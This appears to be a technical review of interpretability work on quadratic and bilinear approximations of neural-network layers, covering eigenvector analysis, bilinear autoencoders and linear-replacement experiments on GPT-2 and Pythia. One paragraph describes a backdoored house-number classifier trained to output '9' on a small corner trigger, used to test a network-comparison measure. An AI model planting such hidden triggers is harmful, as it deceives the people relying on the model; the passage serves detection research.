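A layer in the middle of a language model has no obvious outputs to explain, unlike a digit classifier, which has ten. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the layer's output and used the autoencoders' features as the output directions. They then tested how well a few eigenvectors could predict each feature's activation in three bilinear language models, the largest with 335 million parameters.

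One eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with the true activation, and with two eigenvectors most features exceeded 0.75. Correlations of 0.65 and 0.75 correspond to explaining about 42% and 56% of the variance. These results cover only inputs on which the feature is active, and the correlations are generally lower on other inputs.

They also depend on the autoencoder. In a separate test, Pearce and colleagues trained one autoencoder 16 times as long as another. The average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The low rank therefore depends partly on which features one examines, and one could not tell from a standard quality score whether the autoencoder had trained for long enough.

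The most detailed example is a feature in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. It promotes words such as "good" and "safe" after a negation, in contexts that would otherwise lead to a negative word. Its largest interactions are between input features for negation and input features for negative sentiment. Neither kind has much effect by itself. The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, which are similar in size and opposite in sign, as they would be for a product x₁x₂. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel, but together with a negation it mainly activates the positive one. The two eigenvectors predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it doesn't show how often the method finds circuits this clear.

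### From bilinear layers to ordinary ones

For an ordinary MLP layer or a GLU, Belrose and Rigg apply the same decomposition to the quadratic part of the approximant. The eigenvectors describe the approximant exactly, but they describe the original layer only as well as the approximant fits it.

The approximant also has a linear term, which most of the bilinear networks of Pearce and colleagues lacked because they had no biases. This term can be the larger part, as it is for the ReLU unit with mean 0 in the previous section, so looking only at the eigenvectors would miss most of what such a unit does.

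The linear term also changes how one reads an eigenvector. Let t = eᵢ·(x − μ) be the input's position along eigenvector i, measured from the mean, and let β be the linear slope in that direction. The approximant then contains λᵢt² + βt, so t and −t no longer give the same output. For example, the ReLU unit's approximant, 0.199 + 0.5y + 0.199y², is 0.90 at y = 1 and −0.10 at y = −1. The sign of the eigenvector is still arbitrary, but one now needs β to know which sign of t raises the output.

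The eigenvectors depend on the assumed input distribution, whereas those of a bilinear layer do not. Suppose two ReLU units have perpendicular weight vectors of length one, the same output weight, and inputs with variance 1. The eigenvectors are then the weight vectors, and each eigenvalue is proportional to the density of the unit's pre-activation at zero. This density is 0.399 if the pre-activation has mean 0 and 0.054 if it has mean 2. Changing the assumed input mean can therefore change which eigenvector has the larger eigenvalue, even though the network is the same. If the weight vectors are not perpendicular, it can also rotate the eigenvectors.

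Eigenvalues measure effect per unit of distance, so an eigenvector concentrated on pixels that hardly vary may have a large eigenvalue but little influence on real images. Under a single Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the variance of the term for eigenvector i is 2λᵢ²(eᵢᵀΣeᵢ)², so one can rank eigenvectors by this variance instead. One can also decompose the matrix after whitening the inputs, which makes the variance of the quadratic part equal to twice the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

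Belrose and Rigg illustrate the method with a ReLU network trained on MNIST. For the digit 3, they show the top eigenvector and the linear coefficients at successive points in an unusually long training run. Both begin as noise and gradually come to resemble a 3, though the linear coefficients do so earlier. The images are clearest between steps 2¹² and 2¹⁴ (4,096 and 16,384). After that, the eigenvector fills with visual artifacts, which Belrose and Rigg attribute to overfitting.

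That explanation fits the edge patterns in unregularized bilinear networks, but Belrose and Rigg do not test it with a mask or a differently regularized network. The artifacts could also come partly from directions in which real images barely vary, where training does little to constrain the weights. The figure shows that the approximation can preserve a recognizable pattern. But it covers one eigenvector of one class, and clarity is judged only by eye, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiments on bilinear layers.

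### Making the layer bilinear by fine-tuning

Another option is to train the model further so that its layers become bilinear and need no approximation. Many language models use a GLU whose activation function is Swish, u·sigmoid(βu), with β = 1 (this β is unrelated to the slope above). At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the activation function is linear and the layer is bilinear. Lowering β to 0 gradually during the further training gives the weights time to adjust as the activation function becomes linear.

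Pearce and colleagues tried this on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model already trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens, then trained for another 280 million. They also trained a control model on the same 400 million tokens with β unchanged. The bilinear version's final loss was about 0.05 higher than the control's, or roughly 5% higher perplexity if the loss is in nats, the usual unit. The gap was still shrinking when training ended. In an earlier, shorter run of about 105 million tokens, setting β to zero at the start gave the same final loss as lowering it gradually.

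Fine-tuning takes little compute compared with the original training, and the resulting interaction matrices are exact for any input, with no Gaussian assumption. But they describe a new model, which may compute its predictions differently even if its loss is similar, and the TinyLlama experiments measured only loss. Fine-tuning is the better option for someone who wants an interpretable model of a certain quality. Someone who needs to know what an existing model does would have to show that its features survived the conversion, so an approximant with a known error on the original weights is easier to justify for that purpose.

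### Could eigenvectors replace sparse autoencoder features?

Belrose and Rigg suggest, as future work, using the approximant to find features in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They report no experiment on this. Each MLP layer in a transformer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a vector of length d that runs through the whole model. The layer has d outputs, each with an interaction matrix that has d eigenvectors, which gives d² directions in a d-dimensional space. Such an overcomplete set could in principle give every concept its own direction, as a sparse autoencoder is meant to do. At d = 4,096 it would contain 16.8 million directions, 128 times as many as the autoencoders that Paulo and Belrose compared.

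The main difficulty is that eigenvectors for the same output must be perpendicular, while the features a network uses need not be. Suppose an output equals (a·x)² + (b·x)², where a and b are feature directions of length one at an angle of 60 degrees. The eigenvectors are proportional to a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, and neither eigenvector is a feature direction. Pooling eigenvectors from many outputs does not fix this, because the features are mixed within each output. The problem is worst when a network has more concepts than dimensions, which is the case sparse autoencoders address.

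The d² directions are also not fully independent. By the formula for Qₖ, every eigenvector of an ordinary MLP layer is a combination of its hidden units' weight vectors, and a transformer layer typically has only about 4d of these.

An eigenvector can also have more than one meaning. Pearce and colleagues found an eigenvector for the digit 1 whose positive and negative regions showed 1s with different slants. In a one-layer language model, the top eigenvector for predicting "swim" responded both to phrases like "love to" and to phrases about putting on clothes, where the next word might be "swimsuit". They expect such eigenvectors to be more common in language models, because most features are absent from any given text. A squared overlap can then combine several features that rarely occur together without causing many errors.

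The interaction matrices and their eigenvectors also depend on which output directions one chooses, and the coordinates of the residual stream are not obviously meaningful. Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from sparse autoencoders, which brings back the dependence on data that Belrose and Rigg wanted to avoid. One can also get output directions from the weights alone, by flattening the tensor into a matrix and taking its singular value decomposition. On MNIST, the most important direction found this way separated digits with a strong vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from digits with a strong horizontal one, chiefly 5. Pearce and colleagues judged the results no easier to interpret than those for individual digits.

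Belrose and Rigg acknowledge that a more sophisticated tensor decomposition might work better than eigenvectors. A standard candidate is the canonical polyadic decomposition, which writes a tensor as a sum of as few rank-one terms as possible. These terms do not have to be perpendicular, and under certain conditions they are unique (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026, *Tensor Methods for Language Models*). However, the hidden units of an MLP layer already provide a sum of rank-one terms. If that sum is the shortest one and is unique, the decomposition returns the hidden units, and the original problem was that these have multiple meanings. A useful decomposition would need a criterion other than the fewest terms, such as sparsity.

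On present evidence, eigenvectors are more useful for explaining how a layer computes a known feature than for discovering a complete set of features. Pearce and colleagues used them this way in their language models, and they propose combining them with dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders.

### Later work on quadratic structure

Bilinear autoencoders combine the two approaches. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) trained autoencoders to reconstruct the products of activations instead of the activations. Each unit computes (l·x)(r·x) for learned directions l and r. They grouped units that work together, added up their interaction matrices, and used the leading eigenvectors to find a three-dimensional subspace. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, one such subspace arranged the first digits of years in a circle. About half of the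 roughly 50 groups they inspected had some structure beyond straight lines.

Reading a whole subspace avoids part of the problem with perpendicular eigenvectors, since a + b and a − b span the same plane as a and b. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on Qwen 3.5 with different sparsity penalties. Individual units agreed by only 15–50%, but the subspace spanned by all the units agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. The instability of sparse autoencoders thus seems to lie largely in how they divide up the space. Both papers learn their quadratic functions from a model's activations on text, so neither aims to read features from weights alone, and neither cites polyapprox.

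Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, use interaction matrices to study unlearning, the removal of a specific ability from a trained network. They argue that the components of a bilinear layer can develop independently during training, so that removing one need not disturb the others. The networks they analyze are bilinear from the start and need no approximation.

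Tensor similarity is mathematically closer to polyapprox. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) compare two networks by the average product of their outputs under standard Gaussian inputs, divided by the size of each. Like Belrose and Rigg, they use Isserlis's theorem to calculate the average from the weights. They tested the measure on a house-number classifier that they had trained to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner. They compared pairs of versions of the network from either side of this change with pairs from the same side. On clean images, the similarity of the networks' outputs differed by only 0.09 between the two kinds of pairs. The difference was 0.24 for tensor similarity, and 0.43 when tensor similarity was restricted to the output for 9.

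The measure works only for networks built from multiplications and linear maps, which excludes most current models. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite earlier work by Belrose but not polyapprox. Converting ordinary layers to quadratics would let researchers apply the measure to them one layer at a time, but it would introduce an approximation error. That error could be serious for this use, because a hidden trigger may depend on the rarely firing units that a quadratic fits worst.

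## How well the polynomials fit: evidence from digit classifiers and language models

Belrose and Rigg tested their polynomial approximations on one small MNIST classifier with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. Nobody appears to have published a similar test on a language model, but two papers on GPT-2 and Pythia give indirect evidence.

### The MNIST experiment

Belrose and Rigg trained the classifier on batches of 64 images and saved checkpoints more often early in training than later. At each checkpoint, they fitted a linear and a quadratic approximant. They measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) on samples from a mixture of ten Gaussians, one per digit, each with the mean and covariance of that digit's real images. At the end of training, the quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs.

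The 95% figure is for a quadratic that Belrose and Rigg fine-tuned from the standard Gaussian solution, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on samples from the mixture. The best possible quadratic may fit slightly better, because the fine-tuning may have been incomplete. Belrose and Rigg do not report the FVU before fine-tuning, so the figure shows that some quadratic fits this network well but is little evidence of how well the formula's own coefficients fit. The linear approximant did not need fine-tuning.

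The 95% also comes from artificial digits, though this may matter less for MNIST than for other datasets. Belrose and colleagues generated images from little more than the mean and covariance of each class. The MNIST digits were clearly recognizable, but images based on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, looked nothing like their classes. Networks' accuracy on such images fell later in training, often to below chance, but the drop was very small on MNIST. A high R² on Gaussian samples would be much weaker evidence for a CIFAR-10 classifier, because the network responds to those samples so differently from real photographs.

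A polynomial can also have a high R² and still miss how the outputs vary among images of the same digit. A trained classifier's score for "3" is high on 3s and low on other digits, so differences between digits probably account for much of the output variance. Calculating R² separately for each digit would show how well the polynomial fits the remaining variation.

### Changes during training

Belrose and Rigg used the same measurements to test whether networks learn polynomials of increasing degree. They predicted that a network would start out close to linear, that its linear FVU would then rise, and that its quadratic FVU would start to rise later.

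The linear FVU began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000. The quadratic FVU stayed almost constant over this period, so a quadratic could express nearly all the nonlinearity the network was acquiring. The rise began within roughly one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images and ended after about four passes. It began while the learning rate was still warming up, so the step numbers partly reflect the training schedule. Belrose and Rigg do not describe a later rise in the quadratic FVU, so the experiment supports the first part of their prediction better than the second.

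The researchers did not expect both FVUs to fall in the first few hundred training steps. They suggest that training may first remove noise left by the random initial weights. However, the fall disappears when they replace FVU with KL divergence, which here compares the probabilities that the network and the approximant give to the ten digits.

The difference between the two measures may explain this. FVU divides the error by the variance of the outputs, while KL divergence depends on the absolute size of the error. An untrained classifier and its approximant both give every digit a probability of about 10%, so the KL divergence is tiny even if the FVU is not. If, for example, the output variance then grows from 0.01 to 10 while the FVU falls from 10% to 5%, the mean squared error rises from 0.001 to 0.5, and the KL divergence probably rises too. The later rise in the linear approximant's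 error appears in both measures, so larger outputs alone cannot explain it.

### Simple functions and simple statistics

Belrose and Rigg consider their result broadly consistent with the distributional simplicity bias, the hypothesis that networks use simple statistics of the data, such as means and covariances, before they use more complex ones.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) tested the hypothesis in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* by training image classifiers on imitations of CIFAR-10. One imitation was a Gaussian mixture with the right mean and covariance for each class. For about the first 50 steps, a network trained on it classified real photographs as accurately as a network trained on the real ones. With two imitations that were more realistic, the match lasted about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

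Belrose and colleagues instead trained networks on real photographs and tested them on images of one class edited to have the mean and covariance of another. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the second class, compared with 10% expected by chance. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same bias in diffusion models, which generate images.

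These experiments concern the statistics a network uses, whereas the FVU curves concern the shape of the function it computes. Refinetti and colleagues point out that neither directly implies the other. They studied a single artificial neuron that separated two classes with a straight line throughout training, even though the line's direction depended first on the class means, then on the covariances, and finally on fourth-order statistics.

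Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) argued in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* that SGD first learns an essentially linear classifier and then makes it more complex. The FVU curves on MNIST are more direct evidence for this claim, though for only one network and one dataset.

The average of a quadratic function over a class depends only on that class's mean and covariance. So if a network is close to quadratic, higher-order statistics can have little effect on its average outputs, although they may have influenced which quadratic it learned.

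Changing the training data could help separate the explanations. If a network trained on Gaussian-mixture digits showed the same rise in linear FVU, means and covariances would be enough to produce it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that controlled changes to training data would give the strongest evidence about its effects but are usually too expensive at realistic scales. On MNIST, these experiments would take little compute.

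*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, suggests that networks may learn the most frequent patterns first, and that simple statistics may happen to describe those patterns. Even a consistent order of learning would therefore not prove that networks prefer simple statistics because they are simple.

### Removing the approximant's main directions

Belrose and Rigg also tested whether the classifier relies on the same input directions as its linear approximant. The approximant's slopes form a matrix B with ten rows, one for each digit, and 784 columns, one for each pixel. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes this matrix as

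B = ∑ᵢ σᵢvᵢuᵢᵀ, with i running from 1 to 10.

Each uᵢ is a direction in pixel space, vᵢ is the pattern of digit scores it affects, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. The directions uᵢ have length one and are perpendicular to each other. To remove the k strongest directions from an image x, one subtracts its component along each of them:

x − ∑ᵢ (uᵢ·x)uᵢ, with i running from 1 to k.

Belrose and Rigg applied this projection to all the test images, which were real digits. Removing four directions reduced the ReLU network's accuracy to below 50%. Removing all ten, out of 784 dimensions, reduced it to roughly chance, although people could still read the digits. The accuracy of the linear and quadratic approximants fell at almost the same rate as the network's.

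Once all ten directions are removed, the linear approximant must fail, because Bx is zero for every image and the approximant always gives the same answer. The ReLU network didn't have to fail, because the other 774 dimensions still contained enough information for a person to recognize the digits, and a hidden unit can respond to pixel patterns that have no linear effect on average. Removing the directions still destroyed the network's accuracy, which is good evidence that they are causally important to it.

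This result does not show that the ten directions are sufficient. Testing that would require keeping only those directions and removing everything else. The result also does not show that the network uses the directions linearly, since a network that multiplied the values uᵢ·x together would also need them.

The paper's text reports no control experiment that removes random directions. On average, ten random directions contain only 1.3% of the squared length of a 784-dimensional vector, so removing them would probably do little harm. A stricter control would remove random directions that account for as much variation in the images as the ten chosen ones. If the network still performed well, that would be stronger evidence that it failed in the original experiment because it lost those particular directions, and not merely because the projected images were unfamiliar.

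A random control would not show whether the directions are specific to this network. Any accurate digit classifier has to use some of the differences between digits, so the same projection might also disable a separately trained network. Testing the projection on other networks would help distinguish features of the model from features of the data, the distinction that motivated the method.

Belrose and Rigg also conclude that the approximants capture how the network behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Similar accuracy is only partial evidence for this, because two classifiers can each label half the images correctly without getting the same half right. Comparing their answers image by image would be a better test.

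### Polynomial fits in GPT-2 Small

Peter Balogh studied the MLP layers of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of older, fairly small language models. Balogh fitted functions to activations recorded while the models processed Wikipedia text, so the results do not depend on a Gaussian assumption.

Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, looked for polynomial structure in GPT-2 Small, whose 12 layers are numbered 0 to 11. For each layer tested, Balogh fitted the best linear map and subtracted its prediction from the layer's output. Balogh then selected the 10% of tokens with the largest remainders and reduced their inputs to the 50 directions that varied most. Finally, Balogh fitted polynomials of degree two to seven to these remainders and tested them on held-out tokens.

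The polynomials explained at most 6% of the variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. Balogh's abstract mentions only the 6% limit, although layer 11 is the most nonlinear layer by Balogh's measure. Dividing layer 9's tokens into clusters and fitting each cluster separately did not help. The main exception was paragraph breaks in layer 11, where a cubic explained 45% of the variance.

Balogh argues that polynomials fail because the layers act partly like switches. In layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, one hidden unit is active on only 11% of tokens, mainly when several usually active units are inactive. The layer's output is 2.8 times as large when seven of those units are all inactive as when all seven are active. This would make a quadratic fit difficult, because quadratics approximate rarely active units worst. Balogh did not find the same pattern in GPT-2 Medium or Large, but checked only the units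 with the same index numbers, which have no particular relation to those in GPT-2 Small.

The low scores may also reflect a shortage of data. If the selected tokens were a tenth of the 100,000 that Balogh used, about 7,000 remained for fitting after setting aside 30%. A full quadratic in 50 variables has 1,325 coefficients besides the constant, but a full cubic has 23,425. A full degree-seven polynomial would have about 264 million, so the higher-degree fits presumably left out most products of different inputs. In layer 9, higher degrees made the predictions worse, which Balogh attributes to overfitting. The Gaussian formulas avoid overfitting because they do not fit the coefficients to samples.

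### Replacing a layer with a linear map

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced one MLP layer at a time with a linear map fitted to 10,000 tokens, then measured the change in perplexity on other text. Higher perplexity means the model is worse at predicting the next token.

| Model | Layers tested | Smallest rise in perplexity | Largest rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
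| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 8.6% | 118% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 3.1% | 29% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 7.4% | 32% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 1.9% | 513% |

The figures for GPT-2 Medium exclude its first layer, where Balogh describes the damage as catastrophic. The 513% rise in Pythia-2.8B also came from replacing the first layer, while replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 caused a rise of less than 4%.

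Balogh suggests that the two families differ partly because Pythia's attention and MLP layers work in parallel on the same input, whereas GPT-2's MLP layers come after attention. The MLP in Pythia's first layer therefore receives only the current token's embedding, one of about 50,000 fixed vectors. A Gaussian could describe such inputs poorly. But this can't fully explain the 513%, because the smaller Pythia models have the same design and their perplexity rose by only 9.5–27% when Balogh replaced the first layer.

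Errors also accumulate when linear maps replace several layers. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 raised perplexity by 1.6–2.5%. In a separate test, replacing layers 10 to 13 together raised it by 17.9%, more than the individual increases would suggest. Further training lowered perplexity to 13.5% below the original model's. A control model with no linear layers improved by 14.8% with the same compute, so the gain came mostly from the extra training. As with conversion to bilinear layers, this training produces a different model from the one a researcher set out to explain.

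### Comparing the results

One of Balogh's papers finds little polynomial structure, and the other finds that many layers are nearly linear. These findings are compatible because a small share of tokens accounts for most of the nonlinearity. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, using the linear map raised the prediction loss by only 0.003 on the median token, but by 0.45 at the 95th percentile. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it rises only slightly. The polynomial experiment on GPT-2 Small examined only the most nonlinear tokens, after subtracting the linear part.

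For the same reason, the 6% and 26% are not comparable with the 95% on MNIST, which includes the linear part and covers all the samples. If a linear map explains 90% of a layer's variance and quadratic terms explain 6% of the rest, the full quadratic has an R² of 90.6%, but the quadratic terms contribute only 0.6 percentage points of it. For a single ReLU unit with a mean pre-activation of zero, by contrast, the quadratic term explains 88% of the variance that the best line leaves unexplained.

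Perplexity may rise only slightly when a linear map replaces a layer, either because the map is accurate or because the layer has little effect on the predictions, so perplexity can't substitute for R². In GPT-2 Small, removing the last MLP layer raised perplexity by only 16.9%. The rise in perplexity from a linear replacement is therefore most informative when compared with the rise from deleting the same layer.

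Balogh's results suggest where Gaussian approximants might struggle. Given enough data, a linear map fitted to real activations has a mean squared error on them no larger than that of the linear Gaussian approximant. The approximant would therefore probably fail in the first layer of Pythia-2.8B, where the fitted map also fails. In layers where Balogh's linear maps work well, the approximant could still do worse if the real inputs are far from Gaussian. A quadratic might perform better than either linear map, but Balogh did not measure how much quadratic terms improve the fit over all tokens.

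No published study appears to have applied the Gaussian formulas to the MLP layers of a transformer. Wu and colleagues use closely related Hermite expansions, but for networks with random weights. The TinyLlama experiment by Pearce and colleagues showed that a language model can adapt to bilinear layers with further training, but this does not show how close the model's original layers were to quadratics.

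A direct test on a model such as GPT-2 would take little computation. One could record the mean and variance of each pre-activation on ordinary text, then replace each hidden unit's activation function with its best quadratic approximation under a Gaussian with that mean and variance. The R² and the model's loss on new text would measure how well the approximation works. Repeating the test with quadratics fitted to the recorded pre-activations would separate the error due to the Gaussian assumption from the error due to using quadratics.
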